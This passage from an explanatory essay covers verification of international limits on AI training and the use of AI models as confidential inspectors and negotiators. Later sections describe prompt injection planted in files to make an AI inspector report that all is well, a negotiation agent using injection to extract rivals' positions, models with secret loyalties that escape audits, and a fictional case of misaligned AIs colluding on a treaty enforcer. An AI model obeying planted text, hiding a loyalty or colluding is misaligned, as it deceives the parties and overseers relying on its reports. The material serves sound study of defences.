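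Scher and Thiergart favour the cruder method of limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside, carrying one gigabit a second. The chips could still answer users' questions, because that link can carry millions of words of text a second. But to train a model of 100 billion parameters together with other groups, they might have to send out 200 gigabytes of updates at every step, which would take about 27 minutes. A run of 100,000 steps would take five years. B wouldn't need to see any of A's code or data, though it would need physical access to check the wiring. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens the limit. If they compressed the updates a hundredfold, sending them for the same run would take only 18 days.

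### Power meters and compute accounting

Baker and colleagues' third layer uses simple sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much work A's chips did. B then uses a method called compute accounting to check whether the declared jobs explain all of that work.

Suppose the meters show that 20,000 H100s were busy for 100 days. If they ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they did about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which matches A's declaration. But A may have better software than it admits, which could let the chips run at 50%. They would then have done about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, leaving 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> for secret work. At that rate, the secret operations would reach 10<sup>26</sup> after about 19 months.

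B could assume that A always achieves 50%, but then an honest A that manages only 40% would come under suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could help A reach the assumed efficiency, though this would mean giving a rival technical help. B could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern it expects from the declared work. A cheat might design secret work that produces the expected pattern, and it isn't clear how difficult that would be.

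Errors of this size matter more when A has more chips. If A owns a million, 1% of them could complete a forbidden run in 290 days, so B would have to account for more than 99% of A's computing. Baker and colleagues recommend these sensors only where a small undeclared share is acceptable, and suggest that verification might have to focus on projects with hundreds of thousands of chips. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may therefore be too low to enforce this way against a large AI power. The limit would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

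Power readings reveal little about A's models. Inspectors could read the meters on site under A's supervision, as the IAEA does with its own devices. But the readings show only how heavily the chips were used. To find out what the chips were computing, B also has to repeat some of the computation.

### Re-running a random sample

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. B can take one checkpoint, train it on the data that A says came next, and see whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. This check is the core of a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. In his scheme, chips also log values from their own work so that A cannot invent a training history afterwards. Baker and colleagues use the same method but add power meters, which would work even if A's chips kept false logs.

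Suppose A secretly trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations but declares a run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, divided into 10,000 segments. It hides the extra training in 100 of them, or 1%. If B re-runs one of these, it will get a different result, because the declared data cannot account for so much learning. A randomly chosen segment has a 99% chance of being honest, so the chance that 300 of them all look honest is

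0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05.

As in the earlier example of taking chips apart, checking 300 segments, or 3% of the declared work, gives B about a 95% chance of catching A. B would need to check about 300 even if the run had a million segments, because only the share of false segments matters. If one segment in 1,000 is false, B needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

A's best response is to put all the extra training into a single segment, which B's 300 samples would have only a 3% chance of including. But the model would change abruptly at that point, and B needs little compute to check all 10,000 segments for such jumps. The two methods work well together because sampling is more effective when A spreads the cheating out, and A can't concentrate it without producing a visible jump.

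A could also invent a training history by choosing data that seem to lead to weights it already has. B can make this much harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of data. A random order is not possible in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own training data as it goes, so that kind of training needs other safeguards. A could also submit code that appears to train a model but copies finished weights out of a data file. Baker and colleagues list many possible countermeasures but acknowledge that researchers have tested only some of them and that new attacks may appear.

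Re-running a segment requires A's weights, data and code, so it must happen in one of the jointly guarded clusters described earlier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report that reaches broadly similar conclusions, also combines a jointly verified data centre with special-purpose monitoring hardware. B's result may not match A's exactly, partly because different chips round differently and partly because the same chip can add numbers in a different order each time. The two sides could eliminate this variation, though perhaps at a high cost, or B could estimate how much to expect and look for larger discrepancies. In some training experiments, random variation from the hardware was small compared with the traces of cheating.

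### People who know about the cheating

Training a leading model takes hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of those who build and run the data centres. Baker and colleagues' last three verification layers depend on how hard it is to keep so many people quiet.

One layer is a whistleblower programme. An anonymous email address may not be enough if A's government watches its engineers closely, so A could agree to send relevant employees on regular visits to an office guarded by B. All visits would last the same amount of time, so A couldn't tell who had reported something. Each employee would read A's declarations about their own work on a screen and say whether they were true. Neither side's staff would see the screen, which would protect A's secrets from B and make it harder for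 A to intimidate the employee.

If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, B has a 95% chance of hearing from at least one. If A restricts the secret to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%, and A would presumably choose its most loyal staff. Automation could reduce the number of people A needs, although A would still need some to build the data centres and give the orders.

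B could also interview A's staff and look for contradictions in their answers. Employees might reveal technical secrets by accident, so A and B would have to agree on the topics in advance. A would coach its staff to lie consistently. Better lie detectors would help B, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

The remaining layer is espionage, which doesn't need A's consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But spying has no agreed limits on what it exposes, and B may be unable to show its evidence to other countries without endangering a source. A would respond with the usual counterintelligence methods, such as telling few people and watching them closely.

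Governments have used all three methods for decades and could quickly apply them to a limit on AI training. No one knows how reliable they would be against a state that had carefully planned its deception.

### Why several layers are stronger than one

Suppose network taps, power meters and whistleblowers would each reveal a given violation half the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight, so B catches A 87.5% of the time. But if B analyses the tap and meter data on the same cluster and A has compromised that cluster, both layers fail, leaving B with only whistleblowers and a 50% chance of catching A.

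One layer can also protect the others. To defeat the chips' records, A would need specialists to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them could become a whistleblower. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design at the factory normally requires several people's approval.

B needs to deter cheating, not make it impossible. Cankaya applies the rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a secret run is worth 10 to A and getting caught would mean a loss of 50, any chance of detection above 20% should deter it. The rule is less reassuring if A expects the run to bring a lasting monopoly on advanced AI, because the gain may then outweigh any penalty. A can also practise its attack on a copy of B's equipment and wait to use it until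 it works reliably.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it screens five million and wrongly flags one in a million, B will receive about five false alarms daily. If B treats each as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if B ignores them all, A can pass off real cheating as a malfunction. The two states therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, moving on to closer inspection, and pausing suspect data centres only in extreme cases.

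### Sites that A never declares

Suppose A instead trains the forbidden model in a hidden data centre. All 10,000 segments of its declared run are now genuine, so B would find nothing wrong if it re-ran 300 of them, or even all 10,000. Taps and meters don't help either, since B has installed them only at declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* explicitly excludes undeclared computing from its scope.

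Satellites can spot large data centres, but A could avoid detection by building underground or spreading the training over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips, since only a few companies make them.

Suppose A has registered four million AI chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or one in 400, to the hidden site. If B asks to see 1,200 chips chosen at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is missing. B has to inspect at short notice, or A will bring the missing chips back. Inspectors could begin immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Future chips might prove their approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a chip that answers very quickly must be near the server. But if A extracts a chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place.

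B cannot use the register to find chips that were never on it. A may have bought some before the agreement, smuggled them in or made them in a secret factory. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips are a difficulty and suggest tracing as many as possible afterwards. To find the rest, B would depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has also drafted a treaty to prevent the premature development of superintelligent AI. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. MIRI's researchers rely more on physical access than Baker and colleagues, who aim for six layers that could each work alone. They argue that inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready,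 if governments want an agreement enough to admit inspectors.

### What exists so far

Baker and colleagues do not estimate how long their whole scheme would take to build or what it would cost. Other estimates cover parts of the problem, and Cankaya's figures are design targets.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* | Demonstration of a monitoring device | A small engineering team for a few months |
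| Cankaya | Installing taps and audit facilities | Weeks or months; under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |
| Scher and Thiergart | Designing and testing one type of FlexHEG | Under two years |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Verifying rules on AI in data centres | A few years of serious effort |

Funding has been small compared with the task. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. Together, these amounts are less than 5% of the price of the 10,000 chips in the example.

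By the second half of 2026, engineers had begun to build parts of the system. Amodo, a hardware company, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and will publish both its failures and its successes. Amodo gives no results for either project.

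Both projects are much smaller than a real training cluster. According to Cankaya's *Research Note*, engineers still have to find out whether splitting the optical signals would leave them too weak, and whether factories could make enough taps. The *Research Note* recommends starting with models that are only answering questions and checking a whole training run later. The pilots also monitor only known machines, so they cannot show whether B would find a hidden site.

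## AI systems as confidential inspectors

Suppose A's network traffic, power readings and re-run training segments all match its declarations, but B still suspects that A's engineers plan to move part of a forbidden run to a hidden site. Any evidence would be in millions of messages, design notes and lines of code, which A won't let B's inspectors read. Checking requires reading these files and judging what they mean. A zero-knowledge proof can't do this, because nobody knows how to write "these messages contain no plan to cheat" as an equation.

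An AI model could read one rival's private files inside a sealed computer and tell the other only whether it found a plan that the other was concerned about. The operator would then erase everything the model had read, which is impossible with a human inspector. Scher and Thiergart consider AI-based verification under-explored and possibly very effective, but caution that it depends on how capable and safe AI systems become.

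### A model in place of the honest outsider

Multiparty computation uses cryptography to replace a trusted third party who would see everyone's private data and reveal only the result. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose giving that role to an AI model. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, the inputs they may give it and the answers it may return. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data insecurely. The model examines the company's code and databases and can answer only "yes" or "no".

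Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep no memory of what it reads. Both sides must be able to check exactly how information enters and leaves. The model must be good enough at the task and behave as both sides expect. They imagine building an openly published model into its own chip. The parties could X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, shield it from radio signals, cut the power after each use, and allow it to output only a number from 1 to 10.

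In practice they would run the model in a trusted execution environment, which has the weaknesses described earlier. They add that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips cannot themselves keep data in their memory confidential or guarantee that it disappears after a job, so operators have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again.

Even with perfect hardware, this guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol computes the agreed function correctly, but nobody can prove the same about a model that follows instructions in ordinary language, because the instructions don't define exactly which answers are right. The advantage of using a model is that it takes less computation, since the parties only have to run it once on the data.

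Shumailov and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a precise task. They gave it a thousand small networks of points, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. It recognised only 14% of the correct colourings, so an inspector with this error rate would wrongly accuse most honest parties. Much stronger models exist now, and a few lines of code can do this check perfectly. The model wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself, so a sensible inspector would use programs for exact checks and its own judgement for everything else.

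### An inspection step by step

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which the inspector is an AI system in a sealed environment. Before the inspection, A computes a hash of each file and sends the list of hashes to the inspector. If A later changes a file, its hash no longer matches and the inspection stops. The inspector can list, search and open A's files, up to a limit of, for example, 50 requests per question.

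B then sends questions, such as whether the code can divide a training run between two sites. The inspector answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else. Each answer comes with a signature that ties it to the files the inspector read. B never sees the reasoning. A receives a full log that only A can decrypt, and could show it to a court in a dispute. The log includes B's questions, so A also learns what B suspects.

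Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code implemented what the paper described. He reports that it correctly distinguished a paper's own code from code that belonged to something else. The researchers who published the code had no reason to deceive an inspector, so the test shows that the system can understand code but does not show that it can detect deception. The prototype also relied on outside models such as GPT or Gemini, whose providers could see parts of the files. Rival states would have to run a model inside the sealed environment, which Rowstron expects newer protected chips to make possible for the strongest models.

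Such an inspector could also check code that runs on trusted hardware but that outsiders cannot see. In the Gemini trial described earlier, the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a method in which a model reads such code in a sealed environment and attaches its findings to the code's hash. When a machine later attests that it is running code with that hash, outsiders know that the findings apply without seeing the code.

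### Showing an invention without giving it away

Inventors have a problem much like that of Fearon's state with a secret weapon. Investors won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a solution whose name combines "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) with "AI".

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's help but only 20 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 20, and the investor gets nothing. With protection, each side sends an AI agent into a sealed computer, where the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain over a price. If they agree, the computer releases the invention and the payment together. If either agent walks away, the computer deletes everything. In the model, the two sides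 split the gain of 80 equally, so the price is 60 and the investor keeps a benefit of 40. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium, provided the hardware is secure and the agents serve their owners faithfully.

The arrangement can work despite fairly large pricing errors. The investor gives its agent a spending limit, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to 100 and the fair price is always 60% of the value. Without a spending limit, the investor loses money on average once its agent's pricing errors can exceed 40 in either direction. With a limit of 60, the investor can tolerate errors of up to 60.

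Insecure hardware is a more serious problem. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among five cloud companies so that at least three must combine their shares to reconstruct it. They assume that three colluding companies would have a 4.4% chance of getting caught, and that each would then lose business worth $7.5 billion. On these figures, which they call somewhat ad hoc, collusion pays once the secret is worth more than about $1 billion. Some military secrets are worth far more, and a government that ordered companies to collude might not care about their lost business.

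The agents also have to recognise when it is safe to disclose information. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to act for an inventor and answer an investor's questions. They varied the evidence that the conversation was in a sealed environment, and another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the researchers told the model | Average disclosure |
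|---|---|
| The environment is not sealed | 0.303 |
| The environment is sealed | 0.445 |
| The environment is sealed, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| The environment is sealed, but an attestation check failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by almost half, and a successful check added little on average. Models differed widely, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed far more after a successful check, while GPT-4o disclosed far less. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. The environment was not sealed and the checks were simulated, so the experiment measured only how models respond to evidence of security or its absence. The results still suggest that a rival could get some agents to reveal secrets just by telling them the environment was secure.

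Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried protected talks between AI players in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances. They expected the players to form more alliances if failed talks stayed secret. The players formed fewer and weaker ones, and Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models did not recognise that their talks were protected.

### How much the answers reveal

A yes-or-no answer gives B at most one bit of information. An answer with *n* possible values gives at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so *k* answers give at most *k* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. A thousand yes-or-no answers can reveal up to 1,000 bits, about as much as a sentence of 125 characters. Rowstron's four possible answers give at most two bits each, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits.

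This bound holds even if B manipulates the model. B could trick the inspector into reading out an encryption key one bit at a time, or could have secretly trained it to do so, but the filter would still let through only 80 bits. If the key had 256 bits, B would have to guess the remaining 176, which is impossible in practice.

Shorter secrets are less safe. If A has hidden a missile launcher in one of a million map squares, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to find it, and 80 bits could locate four launchers. An 80-bit allowance renewed every week would total 4,160 bits a year. A and B therefore need a limit for the whole life of the agreement, and A should approve the questions in advance.

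The bound also assumes that only the answers leave the computer. If B can distinguish 1,024 response times, each answer can carry another 10 bits. Rowstron suggests fixing the response time at, for example, 20 minutes, though the prototype does not do this. A session of 40 questions would then take over 13 hours, which is still quick for an arms inspection.

A single bit of information can be extremely valuable. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, merely confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction worked would have helped competing programmes avoid dead ends. A party holding such a secret would have to refuse the question even if a perfect inspector would reveal only the answer.

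Strict limits also make the inspector less useful. In Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and give it a list of questions. The auditor reviews one side's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both sides. The report also covers how good the auditor's access was and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. The operator then deletes the data.

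A page of free text from the auditor could carry thousands of bits, but B couldn't learn from a bare "no" that the auditor had seen only half the files. One compromise would be a fixed form on which the auditor rates the evidence, its own access and any signs of interference, each on a four-point scale. The form would reveal at most six bits. Forethought considers confidential monitoring technologically difficult, because the most useful versions need very high reliability. It suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits, where mistakes would presumably do less damage than in an arms treaty.

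### Planted text and staged evidence

A can also try to manipulate the inspector through the files, for example by hiding a comment in its code that instructs any AI reader to ignore errors and report that all is well. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Rowstron concedes that the inspector cannot avoid such text, because it has to read the files to judge them. The system keeps an encrypted log of everything the inspector read, so A can't later deny having planted the text. That may deter a company that could end up in court, but no court could easily force a rival state to decrypt its log.

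If both sides insist on an open model so that they can examine it, A can also test planted text on its own copy until it finds wording that fools the model. *Auditor-in-a-Box*, a proposal with its own prototype, suggests choosing one of several approved models at random just before the inspection. If A's text fools only one of five models, there is an 80% chance that a different one will read it and perhaps report it. Each side could also add its own secret filter to detect planted text, which the other side could not test its text against.

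Sensitive filters will raise false alarms, so *Auditor-in-a-Box* includes an appeals procedure. For example, the inspector might report a message about "hiding the Geneva run" when Geneva is the name of a surprise party. A can then submit a further question that would settle the matter, and a model answers it inside the sealed environment. A public ledger records every appeal, so B would notice if A kept rewording its evidence until an appeal succeeded.

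These defences have had little testing. *Auditor-in-a-Box* gives no figures for how often planted text succeeds, and nobody with a real interest in breaking the prototype has tried. The public demonstration lets one person sign in as both parties and see all the data.

Staged evidence is harder to deal with because the files may contain nothing suspicious. A could keep its real plans elsewhere and give the inspector convincing invented messages. Hashing the files prevents later changes but doesn't show that they were genuine. Forethought acknowledges that verification becomes substantially harder when an institution manipulates its own data, possibly with the help of AI.

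B can best protect itself by comparing the files with records that A doesn't control. If network taps recorded hashes of A's training data months ago, A can't invent different data now. Engineers' conversations leave no such record. *Auditor-in-a-Box* therefore relies on a human auditor who works inside the company, sets up the automated checks, and returns periodically to see whether they are still connected to the real systems. Replacing that person with software would require a model that can determine whether its surroundings are genuine. Forethought suggests building one as an early experiment, but the models in Bottazzi and Park's study were often willing to accept a claim about their surroundings without checking it.

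### Whose side the inspector is on

Attestation can confirm that the agreed model is running, but not what its developer trained it to do. If a company in A built the model, B may worry that it was trained to overlook A's violations. Researchers say a model has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves someone's interests while appearing to behave normally.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first models that researchers deliberately built with narrow secret loyalties, to test whether auditors could find them. The auditors could see only the models' inputs and outputs. They tried five methods, including direct questioning and an automated auditing tool, and as the title indicates, the loyalties could escape such audits. Rivals could ask for more access, including to a model's weights and training data, which might reveal more. But until a method reliably finds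 such loyalties, neither side has good reason to trust a model the other built.

They could instead have two AI inspectors, one from each side, read the same files. If both clear A, B can be fairly sure that the result was not due to a hidden loyalty to A. If only B's model reports a violation, A's model may be failing to report a real one or B's may be reporting a false one, and the two sides have to investigate some other way. A might accept B's model because the limit on answers would stop it from revealing much of what it read.

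Building one inspector together would not necessarily solve the problem. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor to enforce a treaty between their countries. Both governments trust it, but the systems that designed it are misaligned, and it serves a compromise between their goals instead of the treaty. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but two governments could confirm that the agreed system was running on genuine chips and still be wrong about how it would behave. An inspector that can only answer "yes" or "no" and then loses its memory would have much less power than the system in the story, although it could still hide a violation.

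A model may also favour one side without anyone intending it, for example because it was trained mostly on texts in one country's language. Shumailov and colleagues list bias among the unsolved problems but don't measure it. A and B could measure it by giving the model the same 1,000 sets of invented files twice, once with A's name on them and once with B's. If it reports violations in 50 sets under A's name and in 80 under B's, it is treating the two differently. Real files would be harder to test this way, since their language and technical habits also reveal where they come from.

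Several AI inspectors are much better than one only if they fail independently, as with the layers of verification described earlier. Versions of the same model may all miss the same violation. A weakness in one popular model could affect every treaty and contract that relied on it, and a cheat who found the weakness could exploit it in all of them.

 

It is unclear how much today's models share weaknesses. In Bottazzi and Park's experiment, all ten models, from six companies, disclosed less after a failed security check. After a successful check, Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed more, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same company, disclosed less. The experiment measured willingness to disclose, not mistakes in inspection, so rivals would still have to test their chosen inspectors on the same planted violations and count how many every inspector misses.

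## AI negotiators and mediators

Inspectors can check facts, but A and B also have to agree on terms, and each has reasons to hide how much it would concede. AI systems could help as delegates, which act for one party, or as mediators, which serve all of them. Each party can privately tell a mediator things it would not tell a rival.

Software negotiators are older than language models. Researchers have held a yearly competition for negotiating programs since 2010 (*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, 2026). Each program there starts with a fixed list of issues and a formula for how much its side values every outcome. Language models can also negotiate for people who have no such formula, because the models can interview them first.

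### From priorities to a proposal

Suppose A and B have agreed to limit AI training but must still decide how many inspection visits to allow each year, from 2 to 12, and how long the limit should last, from 2 to 10 years. A wants few visits and a short limit, while B wants many visits and a long limit.

A's delegate first has to find out how much each issue matters to A. Officials may struggle to put numbers on this, so the delegate can ask them to compare packages. Suppose they would accept one more visit a year if the limit were four years shorter, but not if it were only three years shorter. One more visit a year then matters to them about as much as three to four years of the limit's duration. After enough of these comparisons, the delegate might assign 80 of A's 100 points to visits and 20 to duration. B's delegate might arrive at 20 and 80.

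| Package | Visits a year | Length of limit | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split on both questions | 7 | 6 years | 50 | 50 |
| A decides visits, B decides length | 2 | 10 years | 80 | 80 |
| B decides visits, A decides length | 12 | 2 years | 20 | 20 |

Each side scores 30 points more with the swap in the second row than with the even split. Negotiators call such a swap log-rolling. People can find this one by hand, but ten questions with five options each would allow almost ten million packages, and a computer can score them all in seconds.

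A and B could look for the swap by showing each other their points, but this would be risky. For example, if B knew that A would accept any package worth more than 30 points, B could insist on a ten-year limit with eight visits, which gives A 32 points and B 92.

The delegates therefore send their points privately to a mediator, which searches for packages that suit both sides and proposes one. If the two governments also accept or reject it privately, the mediator can announce only whether both accepted, so neither side reveals that it was willing unless the other was too. The proposal itself still reveals some information, because B can infer from a package with two visits and a ten-year limit that A cares mostly about visits.

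### What honesty costs

A may gain by lying to the mediator. Suppose A claims to care equally about both questions, and the mediator looks for the best package that gives both sides the same score. By A's false figures, the swap is worth only 50 to A but 80 to B, so the mediator evens the scores by shortening the limit to about eight years. A's true score rises to about 85 and B's falls to about 62. If both sides lie this way, the mediator can find nothing better than an even split, and both may end up with 50.

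Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no complete solution even in a simple deal. A seller owns one object, a buyer may want it, and each knows only its own value for it. A complete solution would ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, make honest reporting each side's best choice, give neither side reason to expect a loss from taking part, and require no money from outsiders. No set of rules can do all of this if the two ranges of possible values overlap and any value within them can occur.

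Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1 million. A mediator could make honesty pay by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and giving the seller the buyer's stated value, since neither could then improve its own price by lying. But if the seller's value is £400,000 and the buyer's is £600,000, the buyer pays £400,000 and the seller receives £600,000. Someone has to supply the missing £200,000. The smallest average subsidy that works is

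∫ *F*<sub>S</sub>(*t*) (1 − *F*<sub>B</sub>(*t*)) d*t*,

where *F*<sub>S</sub>(*t*) is the chance that the seller's value is below *t*, and 1 − *F*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) is the chance that the buyer's value is above it. In this example, with values in millions, the formula becomes the integral of *t*(1 − *t*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or about £167,000. The possible gains from trade also average 1/6, so the outsider would have to put in as much as the trade creates.

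Without a subsidy, the best rules allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £250,000. The average gain is then about £141,000, which is 84% of what was possible. The rules block seven in sixteen worthwhile trades, but only those with the smallest gains.

In one simple game, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. The seller asks for more than the item is worth to them, and the buyer offers less. For example, a seller who values the item at £400,000 asks for about £517,000, and a buyer who values it at £600,000 offers about £483,000. They don't trade, although a deal would have made them £200,000 better off in total.

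Even a perfectly discreet and intelligent mediator could not recover the missing 16%. For any bargaining procedure, a mediator could ask each side for its value, work out how that side would rationally have bargained, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because it would only mislead the mediator bargaining on its behalf. Every procedure therefore has the same results as some mediator to whom both sides report honestly, which economists call the revelation principle. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no such mediator can achieve the full gains.

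A profit-seeking mediator makes the loss larger. In the same example, its most profitable rules allow a trade only if the values differ by at least £500,000. These rules halve the total possible gain, and the mediator keeps half of what remains. Rivals who hire a company to mediate would probably do better paying it a fixed fee than letting it set its own terms.

### When the loss is smaller

The 84% applies only to this example. An even simpler procedure flips a coin to decide who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer, 2021) cites a proof that this procedure always achieves at least about 12% of the possible gains. It would achieve 75% in the example above, so the 12% is a worst-case guarantee and a poor guide to typical results.

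The theorem also does not apply if a single deal would suit both sides whatever their private information. In Fearon's model war always wastes something, so such a deal may well exist. In the earlier example where A did not know how costly war would be for B, a mediator could propose 70, which B would always accept. But A expects about 77 from demanding 90 and risking war, so it has no reason to use this mediator unless it gets something else in return.

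Rivals who expect to negotiate for decades have another reason to be honest, since a side caught exaggerating will find it harder to win concessions later. A side can also give the mediator evidence for some of its claims, for example by letting an AI inspector confirm how many chips it owns. Evidence about intentions is harder to produce, and no inspector can measure how much a government would mind losing a war.

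Negotiating over more issues can also help, because a side with a fixed number of points can only claim to care more about one issue by saying it cares less about another. This limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it, as A's lie about visits and duration shows. *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, adds that the result can fail when the parties trade an adjustable quantity instead of a single object. Many treaty terms, such as the number of visits, are adjustable.

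The theorem also assumes perfectly rational bargainers. People often can't work out which lie would help them most, so they may decide honesty is safer. AI delegates could weaken this protection because they may be much better at finding the most profitable lie.

### AI mediators and human groups

In the best-known experiment with an AI mediator, Tessler and colleagues trained a language model called the Habermas Machine to help groups discuss social and political issues rather than bargain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each member writes an opinion, and the model drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. The members criticise the draft, and the model revises it.

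In their study of 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the mediation, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions with one another.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the quality of the statements is probably no longer the main obstacle. But the participants had little to gain by misstating their opinions and nothing to lose by endorsing a statement. Rivals dividing money or power would have more reason to mislead the mediator. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the same system, notes that relatively little research has examined how well language models perform such tasks.

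In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. They preferred an adviser, which left the decisions to them, but total gains were highest when AI delegates bargained for them. A government that insists on approving every offer may therefore give up some of those gains. Approving only the final package would be a reasonable compromise if officials have time to study it.

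### Agents that bargain with each other

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so only the instructions differed. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The final count was more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

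In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents and scored each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often, which raised their average results in the rental and job negotiations. When they reached a deal, however, they got less from it than cold agents, while dominant agents got more.

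The overall winner had instructions to work out its own goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making any offer. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value of its deals and in the 93rd for the value it kept for itself.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. A government's AI delegate could be tricked into revealing its minimum terms in the same way. The government could avoid this by not telling the delegate those terms and using an ordinary program to reject offers below them. Either side could attack an AI mediator this way, so a mediator that accepts only point scores is safer than one that reads free text.

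Agents that know what the other side wants don't always use the knowledge well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) gave language models information about a partner's priorities in a multi-issue negotiation. The models understood the priorities early and accurately, but the better-informed side did not reliably get a better deal. The models often conceded what the partner wanted without asking for something they valued more in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. Requiring agents to state each trade explicitly made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the final deals more efficient. For a negotiation like the one over visits and duration, it may be better to have a language model conduct the interviews and an ordinary search program choose the package.

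*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tests how AI agents bargain when one side has private information. In its simulation, a buyer who knows the likely demand for a product negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who does not. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations, reached a deal in 98.9% of them, and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains before counting the cost of delay. The 84% limit does not apply here because only the buyer had private information.

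However, the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, whereas perfectly rational players would have needed 1.25. The extra rounds used up 21% to 34% of the possible gains, depending on how costly delay was. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking each contract's profit before a weaker agent can accept it.

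### When one side has the stronger model

Liang and Xu found that within one family of models, the stronger model tended to get more of the gains. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. The pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

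Using the same model on both sides does not guarantee an even division either:

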